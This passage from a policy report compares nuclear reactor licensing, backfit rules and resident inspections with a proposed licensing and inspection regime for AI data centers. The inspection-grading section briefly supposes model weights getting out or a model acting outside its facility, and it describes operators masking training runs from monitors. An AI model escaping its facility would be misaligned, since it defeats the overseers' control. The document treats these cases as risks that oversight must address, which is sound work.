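The Atomic Energy Act limits a reactor license to 40 years. In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC repeats its 1991 finding that Congress adopted the limit "for antitrust and financial reasons", not for safety or security. Smaller power suppliers feared that the first licensees would monopolize a technology taxpayers had paid to develop, so they wanted licenses to expire. Utilities wanted enough time to pay off a plant, which took about 40 years for a large power station.

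Designers then used the 40-year term as an engineering assumption. They calculated how brittle the steel vessel would become after 40 years of radiation, and how many times the pipes could heat up and cool down in that period. Owners of data centers with a compute license could similarly design their security to last as long as the license term.

### What the NRC reviews at renewal

License renewal focuses on aging in parts that are both passive and long-lived. A passive part does its job without moving or changing its state, like the reactor vessel, a pipe, a concrete wall or a cable. A long-lived part is one the owner doesn't replace on a schedule. Regular tests reveal a worn pump because it delivers too little water, but a pipe can get thinner for years without affecting any instrument. For each of these parts, the owner must show how it will find and manage the effects of aging. The owner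 must also redo any safety calculation that assumed 40 years of use. The NRC reviews the environmental effects of running the plant longer.

The renewal review leaves out most other subjects, including diesel generators, guards, operator training and emergency plans, because the NRC already oversees them day to day. It also doesn't test whether the plant would meet the standards for a new one. Opponents generally can't use a renewal hearing to argue that too many people now live nearby.

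In 1991, the NRC limited each renewal to 20 years so that it could check its understanding of how plants age before granting more time. It has since renewed the licenses of nearly all operating plants, extending them from 40 to 60 years, and has renewed several a second time, to 80 years.

A reactor can also run past the expiration date on its license if the owner files a sufficient renewal application at least five years before that date. The old license then stays in force until the NRC decides. Indian Point Unit 2 in New York ran this way from September 2013 to September 2018, while the NRC and the state dealt with disputes over its renewal. The rule protects owners from delays at the NRC, but as a result, expiration alone rarely forces a reactor to shut down.

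The Administrative Procedure Act applies the same principle to federal licenses generally. A compute license would therefore stay in force while the regulator reviewed a timely renewal application, unless Congress wrote an exception.

### The proposal for 40-year renewals

The July proposal would let each renewal last up to 40 years. A plant now in its first renewal could run for 100 years in total, and one with a second renewal could reach 120. The NRC says it has found no fundamental gaps in the understanding of how plants age that owners couldn't deal with under existing rules. But its current guidance covers only 80 years of operation, so an owner who wants to run a plant longer would have to consider what the guidance leaves out.

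The change could push a license past the Act's 40-year limit. Under current rules, a renewed license replaces the old one immediately and covers the years left on it plus up to 20 more. Owners can't apply until 20 years or less remain, so the new license lasts at most 40 years. A 40-year renewal granted with 20 years remaining would last 60, so the NRC would issue a separate license that starts when the old one ends. It has asked for comments on how to make owners prepare for aging before that second license takes effect.

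The NRC would also drop the rule that bars owners from applying for renewal more than 20 years before a license expires. The owner of a new plant could apply at any time during its first 40 years, and an early approval would settle how the plant may operate from year 40 to year 80. The agency has already granted exemptions from the limit where similar plants had enough operating experience. That reasoning works for another large water-cooled reactor, but not for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant, which would be the first of its kind.

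The same package contains a better idea for AI. Early site permits, which approve a location in advance, would no longer expire, but findings that can go out of date, such as those on earthquakes and nearby population, would count as settled for only 20 years. Power Magazine describes this as letting a developer keep a site "banked" indefinitely. A compute license could similarly last for many years, while the evidence behind it would expire much sooner.

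### When the NRC can impose new requirements

Owners also want to know whether the rules will change during the license term. The current text, eCFR's *Backfitting*, defines backfits to include changes to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization that result from a new rule or from NRC staff interpreting an old rule in a new way. For recent plants, protection against backfits begins when the NRC issues the construction permit or combined license.

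The NRC must normally show that a backfit would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection, and that this increase justifies the cost, before imposing it. The NRC considers the reduction in public risk, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of installation and downtime, any added complexity, and the plant's age and design.

The cost test doesn't apply in three cases:

1. The plant doesn't comply with its license, an NRC rule or order, or the owner's written commitments.
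2. The plant needs the change to provide adequate protection.
3. The NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate protection.

In the second case, the NRC must act whatever the cost. If several methods would work, the owner can usually choose which to use. The NRC must document its reasons for using an exception, but in an emergency it can order the change first and explain in writing afterward.

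A simplified example with invented accident figures shows how the term affects the cost test. New equipment would reduce the frequency of a severe accident by 10⁻⁵ a year, and such an accident would expose the public to a combined 1 million person-rem (the dose in rem added up over everyone exposed). NRC guidance values each person-rem avoided at about $5,200, so the benefit is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁶ × $5,200 = $52,000 a year.

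That comes to about $2.1 million over 40 years and $260,000 over five, before discounting. A $1 million change would pass the test at a plant with 40 years left but fail at one with five. A real analysis would also count property damage and cleanup, but improvements would still be harder to justify at plants with less time left.

In March 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered plants to prepare portable pumps and generators. The order didn't need a cost test because the NRC issued it as a matter of adequate protection. NRC staff also wanted filters on the containment vents of 31 reactors with designs similar to those at Fukushima, at roughly $15 million per reactor, and this proposal did need a cost test. The calculated benefits didn't cover the cost, and the staff relied on factors they couldn't put a price on, such as defense in depth. The commissioners declined to order the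 filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015.

The rule also limits the staff's ability to change their minds. In 2015, NRC staff told the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois that its analysis of certain safety valves broke the rules, although the agency had accepted that analysis years earlier. The owner appealed, and in 2016 the NRC's executive director reversed the staff's decision. AI reviewers would change their minds more often because research on AI models moves faster.

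The September 2026 package would revise this process. gHale describes the change as an update to how the NRC sets "new or revised requirements for existing facilities", which doesn't show whether the test would become stricter. The July package points toward a stricter test. It would stop the NRC from changing a certified reactor design merely to make plants more alike. This responds to an instruction in Executive Order 14300 to set "stringent thresholds" for design changes during construction.

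In December 2025 the NRC proposed conditional expiration dates for several of its own rules that it considers obsolete, including the one on aircraft impacts, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*.

### What investors gain, and what the regulator loses

A long license term makes a reactor easier to finance. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion, and lenders charge 8 percent interest and require full repayment before the license expires. The owner would pay about $840 million a year under a 40-year license and $1.49 billion under a 10-year one. Protection from backfits also reassures lenders that the regulator won't require another billion dollars of work in year 12.

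These rules make existing plants slower to reflect new safety knowledge. Renewal doesn't reopen most of a plant's licensing basis, and a backfit has to pass the cost test unless an exception applies. A reactor designed in the 1960s can therefore keep some features into the 2050s that the NRC wouldn't accept in a new plant. That may be tolerable for a technology whose main hazards engineers have studied for decades, but much of the important evidence about AI will arrive after regulators issue the first licenses.

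Singapore's new data center law gives the regulator far more freedom. Under the bill, the regulator sets the length of each license, and the operator must apply for renewal at least a year before it expires, unless the government sets another period. If the operator applies on time, the old license stays in force. The regulator can change any license condition at any time, but must first give the operator notice and at least 28 days to object. It can skip the notice if something has happened that seriously affects the integrity of the data center's operation.

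The bill has no equivalent of the NRC's cost test. Singapore can probably omit one without driving owners away, because data center capacity there is scarce, and the bill even allows companies to compete for licenses. If an American regulator had the same powers, owners might build elsewhere.

### How long AI chips last

Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, and they disagree about how long that is. Alphabet has used six years for its servers since 2023. In January 2025, Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate from six years to five for some equipment, citing the pace of AI development. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that the real useful life is two to three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176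 billion between 2026 and 2028.

At $45,000 per chip, the example facility cost about $4.5 billion. That is an annual expense of $1.5 billion if spread over three years, or $750 million if spread over six. The true difference is smaller, because the total includes the building and power equipment, which last longer than the chips.

Failure records don't support a chip life of only two or three years. In Meta's Llama 3 training run, faulty chips caused 148 of the 419 interruptions mentioned earlier, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. At that rate, about 9 percent of chips would have a fault each year. Even if every fault destroyed a chip, three quarters of chips would survive three years and 57 percent would survive six. Many faulty chips work again after a restart or repair.

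Burry's stronger argument is that a working chip can become uneconomical. If a new chip does three times as much work per watt, an owner with a fixed power supply gives up a lot of revenue by keeping the old one. But old chips have stayed in demand. Google said in late 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully used, and the cloud company CoreWeave said it had rented out returned H100s at 95 percent of their original price. Both companies have an interest in chips lasting a long time, and their evidence comes from a period of shortage. It seems reasonable to guess that a chip will get three to six years of frontier use, followed by some years of lighter work.

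### How much would change during one term

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, across all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Nvidia has introduced a new generation of data center chips about every two years, with Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. If all three trends continued, license terms would span the following changes.

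| Term | Chip generations | Computing power sold per quarter | Capacity to run agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 6 times | 21 times |
| 5 years | 2 or 3 | 98 times | About 2,100 times |
| 40 years | 20 | 8 × 10¹⁵ times | 3 × 10²⁶ times |

The 40-year figures are impossible. If the example facility grew in line with chip sales, and chips did twice as much work per watt every two years, after 40 years it would need about nine times as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

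The five-year figures are also uncertain. Growth in sales has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. If it fell to 1.5-fold a year, sales would rise about eightfold in five years instead of 98-fold. The agent figure covers a single year, and much of it comes from a change in chip design. Epoch expects that pace to slow. Neither estimate measures how capable or dangerous models will be, but they suggest that by the last year of a five-year license, the industry would be very different from the one described in a safety analysis written for the first year.

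The example facility's computing rate would stay the same because its license sets a maximum, but the assumptions behind its security would age, much as a reactor's pipes do. For example, the theft analysis assumes that 2 terabytes of weights would take more than four days to send, even when compressed. If developers could fit an equally capable model into 200 gigabytes after three years, a compressed copy would take about 11 hours to send. A daily check could then come too late, even though the device that limits traffic would still pass every test.

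### Four ways to set the term

A short fixed term is the simplest option, and five years would roughly match the life of the chips. If lenders insisted on repayment within the term, at 8 percent interest the example facility would pay about $1.1 billion a year under a five-year license and $2.5 billion under a two-year one. A 40-year license would save the owner little, because lenders wouldn't finance chips for that long. If 300 sites held licenses and each renewal took 5,000 hours to review, a five-year term would bring an average of 60 renewals a year and require about 170 full-time reviewers. A two-year term would bring 150 renewals a year and require about 420 reviewers.

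A fixed term gives the regulator the most leverage just before the license expires. Much of that leverage disappears if a timely renewal application keeps the old license in force, but without such a rule, a delay at the regulator could shut down a facility whose operator had done nothing wrong.

A second approach ends the license after a major change, such as when the owner replaces a quarter of the chips or a model reaches a set level of capability. The review then happens when it is most useful. But lenders can't predict when the license will end, and reviews would bunch up whenever Nvidia released a new generation of chips. A capability trigger also gives the owner a reason to test its models less thoroughly, and it threatens the license just when the owner has its most valuable product. The regulator would have to run the tests itself, and it would do better to pause further training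 than to end the whole license.

Britain uses a third model. Its nuclear site licenses have no end date, but at least every ten years the owner must compare the plant with modern standards and make any improvements that are reasonably practicable. This requirement goes further than Part 54, which mainly covers aging. The regulator can also add license conditions at any time, and reactors need its consent to restart after their periodic shutdowns, so it can put pressure on an owner without revoking the license.

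British regulators can finely adjust a reactor's permission to run, as they did at the Hunterston B plant in Scotland. In March 2018, inspectors found more age-related cracks in the graphite core of Reactor 3 than the owner had expected, and the reactor stayed shut until August 2020. The Office for Nuclear Regulation then let it run for about six more months. It set the limit as the total heat the reactor had produced over its life, because graphite's aging depends more directly on use than on time. A compute license could similarly set its limit in total FLOP, so that faster chips would bring the next review sooner.

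An open-ended license reassures lenders as long as the regulator can't add conditions too freely. Ten years between reviews would be far too long for AI, but reviewing 300 sites every two years would be manageable if the reviews covered only assumptions that could have changed. If each review took 1,000 hours, the regulator would need about 80 reviewers.

The fourth option builds the expiration date into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip with a second processor that controls what the chip may do. The second processor could require an unexpired license for computations above a set size. The regulator would issue the license as a digitally signed file, and the processor would check the signature and date before letting the job run. It could also block a chip whose owner hadn't installed a software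 update within, say, three months. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and perhaps disable the chip permanently.

Chip licenses would give the regulator great leverage, since it could stop a facility by not renewing them. That would worry lenders. It should also worry the regulator, because a fault in its licensing computer could stop every site in the country. Issuing 90-day licenses and renewing them every 30 days would leave at least 60 days to repair a fault. However, that margin would make the system useless as an emergency stop, because a chip might keep running for up to 90 days after the regulator refused to renew its license.

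The hardware also isn't ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and limited to simpler rules. A chip needs a clock its owner can't turn back, or a counter that records how much work the chip has done. The law would have to specify what happens if an owner has applied for renewal on time but the chip's license has run out, since the usual rule would keep the legal license in force.

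### Terms for the example facility

The British approach fits the example facility best, though the intervals should be much shorter and the penalty should affect training before it affects customers. The terms might read as follows.

1. The license to operate the site has no end date.
2. Every two years, or after 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training if that comes sooner, the owner must compare its safety analysis with current threats, chips and models. It must send the regulator the results and any changes it proposes.
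3. If the owner files on time, it may keep starting runs up to the size already approved for six months while the regulator decides. After that, it may not start runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until the regulator accepts the review. Customers may keep using approved models.
4. The regulator may add a requirement if the benefit justifies the cost. It needs no cost test to make the owner meet a security standard in the license or to deal with a serious danger.
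5. The owner has 90 days to comply with a new requirement, unless the regulator explains in writing why the danger can't wait.

At 40 percent utilization, the facility would reach 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in just under two years if it did nothing but train, or in less than one year with chips twice as fast. Congress would have to write the six-month limit into the law, because the Administrative Procedure Act would otherwise let the old permission continue until the regulator decided.

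The fourth term would work differently under the two kinds of security rule discussed earlier. Under a fixed 10-megabit limit, the owner still complies after the weights shrink to 200 gigabytes, and the regulator has to justify a lower limit. Under a rule that nobody may be able to copy the weights out within four days, the owner no longer complies and must fix the problem at its own expense. Lowering the limit to 4 megabits would restore compliance, because the compressed copy would then take about 4.6 days to send. Lenders would prefer the fixed limit, but the four-day rule would make the owner look for this kind of aging before the regulator found it.

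## Inspecting a licensed facility

An owner that no longer meets its license terms may not know it, or may not report it. The NRC therefore keeps inspectors at every operating plant, sends specialist teams, and collects performance figures from the owners. A compute regulator could copy most of this, but some of the evidence it needed would be in a developer's offices, far from the data center.

### Resident inspectors and the baseline program

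At least two NRC resident inspectors work full time at each operating plant. They watch the control room, walk through equipment areas, observe the owner's periodic tests, and read the database where plant staff report faults, called the corrective action program. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the owner must give them an office and the same access its own employees have. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming.

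Resident inspectors carry out much of the baseline inspection program, the minimum that every plant receives however good its record. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices do the rest. Before this year's changes, the program took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, according to King (2026), *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. The program is part of the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC began in 2000 because its previous way of grading plants was inconsistent and highly subjective.

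Owners also report performance indicators every quarter. One counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours the reactor runs. The indicator is green for three or fewer shutdowns, white for more than three, yellow for more than six, and red for more than 25.

### How the NRC grades a finding

Inspection findings use the same four colors. The color depends on how much the owner's failure added to the plant's core damage frequency.

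| Color | Added core damage frequency per year | Usual response to one finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10⁻⁶ | The owner corrects the fault |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Follow-up inspection |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Broader team inspection |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | Review of how the whole plant is run |

The thresholds for large early release frequency are ten times lower. The NRC uses fixed criteria for subjects that a risk model doesn't cover well, such as guards and emergency planning.

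Suppose poor maintenance leaves one emergency diesel unable to start for 30 days. In the event tree for a loss of grid power, having one diesel out raises the core damage frequency by about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Thirty days is 8.2 percent of a year, so the fault adds 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, which makes the finding White. It would have been Green if staff had noticed the fault within four days. If both diesels were out for 30 days, the increase would be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the finding would be Red.

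### Davis-Besse

The system had its worst failure two years after it started. In early 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a hole in the lid of its reactor vessel, but the NRC considered the plant a good performer that needed only baseline inspections.

Cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid. At Davis-Besse, the water leaked through a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that let control rods pass through the vessel head, and the acid ate into the surrounding steel. There were signs of this for years. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters on radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two instead of monthly. Workers repeatedly washed boric acid off the air coolers. During refueling in April 2000, plant staff photographed rust-red deposits running down from the head. NRC inspectors knew about the filters and coolers, and a resident inspector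 had seen the report on the deposits, but nobody at the agency connected these signs.

In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up in another plant's nozzles, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for its next refueling shutdown, at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down sooner. The owner then offered to shut it down on February 16 and take some precautions until then, and the NRC accepted.

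The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. NRC managers had also wanted something close to proof of danger before acting, though the law allowed them to act if they lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. They relied on the owner's account of its past inspections, and the company later acknowledged that employees had misled the agency about those inspections.

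In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football. The acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back water at more than 2,000 psi. The NRC later graded the finding Red and estimated the chance of core damage in the preceding year at about 6 in 1,000.

An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency adopted most of them. The agency ordered regular inspections of vessel heads at similar reactors, trained inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion, and improved how it tracked problems across plants. It also told inspectors to examine more closely faults that owners had tolerated for years, and in 2006 it added safety culture to its assessments.

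### The March 2026 overhaul

On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved the largest change to the inspection program since 2000. King's paper, which set out the staff's proposal, gives these annual inspection hours for a typical site.

| Area | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
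| Corrective action, indicators and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners changed these figures somewhat. They moved a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every third year (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026), which removes another 117 hours a year on average. They also kept a smaller version of a team inspection of corrective action programs that the staff had wanted to drop, which restores some hours. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the overall cut at 38 percent. Each site keeps both of its resident inspectors.

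The staff's main argument was that plants have improved. King reports that events the NRC counts as possible precursors to an accident fell by about 60 percent over 25 years, and that emergency shutdowns are about half as frequent as in the program's first five years. Many inspections also found little. Over ten years, the procedure for corrective action programs produced 972 findings, of which 12 were White, and the team inspection found none of those 12.

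The NRC also raised its threshold for minor findings. To be documented as a finding, a fault must now have had an actual effect, such as disabling a safety system. If it only reduces a safety margin, the owner still has to fix it, but it won't appear as a finding in the public inspection report.

Two commissioners supported most of the package but objected to parts of it. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, points out that inspection hours had risen to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012, so the staff's comparison with 2000 made the program look steadier than it was. He also recalls a lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had been too busy licensing new plants to watch existing ones. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), argues that inspectors use engineering inspections to look for equipment that is close to failing, so most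 findings should be minor. Both wanted to keep those inspections annual. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), Nieh, the chairman, pushed for the three-year interval, arguing that inspectors can sample engineering work through other procedures.

An NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find" (Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency*). The employee didn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident but thought inspectors would miss more. The NRC staff's own list of drawbacks includes missing hidden design faults and noticing a plant's decline later. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC for the analysis behind its reforms and questioned whether the agency had properly evaluated their combined effect on safety.

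By 2028, owners will also take over from the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test their guards, and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that Congress, after the September 11 attacks, required the NRC to lead them.

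Plant performance has improved, which probably justifies some reduction in inspections. But the NRC cut inspections and raised the threshold for documenting findings at the same time. If the number of minor findings now falls, nobody will be able to tell from the count whether plants improved, inspectors looked less, or the higher threshold kept findings out of the record. Davis-Besse shows why minor findings matter, because its clogged filters would have looked minor. The overhaul even reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion.

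### Evaluators inside AI companies

The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models themselves. Hashim and colleagues note that the two rival bills would leave testing to independent verification organizations. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of the draft's sponsors, says the draft "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for evaluators inside AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 outline for legislation.

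Outside auditors may arrive sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire them. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to please it, unlike a government evaluator.

These evaluators would do a different job from the NRC's resident inspectors. An evaluator at a developer's headquarters could test the model but wouldn't notice an extra cable in a data hall, so a compute license would require people in both places.

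### What an inspector could see at the example facility

Two resident inspectors at the example facility could check many of the license terms without the developer's help.

| Subject | What residents can check on site | What needs the developer's records or models |
|---|---|---|
| Power | How hard each hall is working | What the chips are computing |
| Chips | Serial numbers in a random sample | Whether a run also uses chips elsewhere |
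| Network links | Cables and the volume of traffic | What encrypted traffic contains |
| Activity logs | Whether the two copies match | Which model each job belongs to |
| Staffing | Whether a shift lead is on duty at 3 a.m. | What the approver knew before signing for a run |
| Evaluations | Whether a run paused when results were late | Whether the results are right |

Power readings are most useful for checking the logs. Suppose the logs for one hall show 10²⁶ FLOP of work over 90 days, but the meter shows it running at full load throughout. At 40 percent utilization, the hall would have done about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips may have run less efficiently than that, or almost half the work may be missing from the logs. The inspector can't tell which from the meter alone, but knows which hall to investigate. Large training runs can also make a hall's power use rise and fall as thousands of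 chips pause together to exchange data. An owner could hide that pattern by giving the chips dummy work during the pauses.

Inspectors cannot detect some other violations from the facility's records alone. Under the draft license, further training of an existing model counts toward the same total as the original run. Suppose the tenant in two of the halls loads a model that it trained elsewhere with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is above the 10²⁶ threshold for notifying the regulator, but the facility's logs show only the second run. The first would appear in the tenant's records, which may be at its headquarters in another state. The license should therefore require the owner and every tenant to open their records to inspectors, wherever they keep them.

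An AI regulator could grade findings by how many safeguards still worked, though not by added accident frequency. If one of the two devices that limit outgoing traffic failed and staff didn't notice for a month, the finding would be White. If both failed but no weights got out, it would be Yellow. It would be Red if weights got out or a model acted outside the facility. Small signs can add up, as they did at Davis-Besse, so the resident inspectors and evaluators should also meet every month to review every unexplained oddity, however minor.

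### Inspectors for ten facilities

At the NRC's old rate of 2,018 hours each, ten facilities like the example would need 20,180 hours of direct inspection a year. If an inspector works 1,760 hours a year and spends half of them on direct inspection, with the rest going to preparation, reports, travel and training, the ten facilities would need about 23 inspectors under the old program and about 14 at the proposed 1,245 hours each. Two resident inspectors at each site would already make 20, so the regulator could reduce the staff to 14 only by having fewer than two at some sites.

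If the ten facilities served five developers, with four evaluators for each developer, the evaluators would add 20 people to the 23 inspectors. Supervisors and support staff might increase that number by a quarter, to about 54. At $300,000 each, they would cost $16 million a year, or $1.6 million per facility, which is about the cost of leaving a hall idle for two days.

The true number could easily be half or double that. A data center has no radiation program and far fewer pumps and valves than a reactor, but its software changes every day. Two residents working ordinary weeks would also be present for less than half the hours the halls run. Keeping one inspector on site around the clock at all ten facilities would take about 55 people, and the money would be better spent on automatic meters and surprise visits at night.

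Resident inspectors make sense only at the largest sites. Stationing two at each of 300 licensed sites would take 600 people, so the regulator would have to inspect the smaller ones through visits.

### Capture and leaked secrets

An inspector who works beside the same people for years may start to see problems their way. The NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant and restricts the stocks its employees may own. It also tracks whether residents have diverse enough experience to stay objective. That measure was red in 2025, which the agency attributes to the government shutdown (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*). Staffing also fell below 90 percent at seven resident offices during the year.

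The temptation would be greater in AI, because a developer could offer an evaluator several times a government salary. A law could make evaluators wait, say, a year after leaving before they join a company they had inspected, although that would make recruiting harder. Regular visits by inspectors from other sites would also help. Crowell and Marzano both wanted to keep the corrective action team partly because its members come from outside the plant.

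Moving evaluators between companies reduces the risk of capture but makes leaks more likely. Someone who spent two years inside one developer would know training methods that its competitors would pay heavily for. Evaluators could spend a year on other work before moving to a rival, so that many of the secrets they know would be out of date. Federal law already makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization. If the evaluators worked for independent verifiers instead, companies would have to rely more on contracts and ordinary trade secret law.

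Evaluators can test the model on the developer's own machines and take away only their findings, so they don't need a copy of the weights. If 400 employees can already use an unreleased model, four evaluators add 1 percent to the number of people a spy could target. A team with access to all five developers would be a much more attractive target, so each evaluator should have access to only one.
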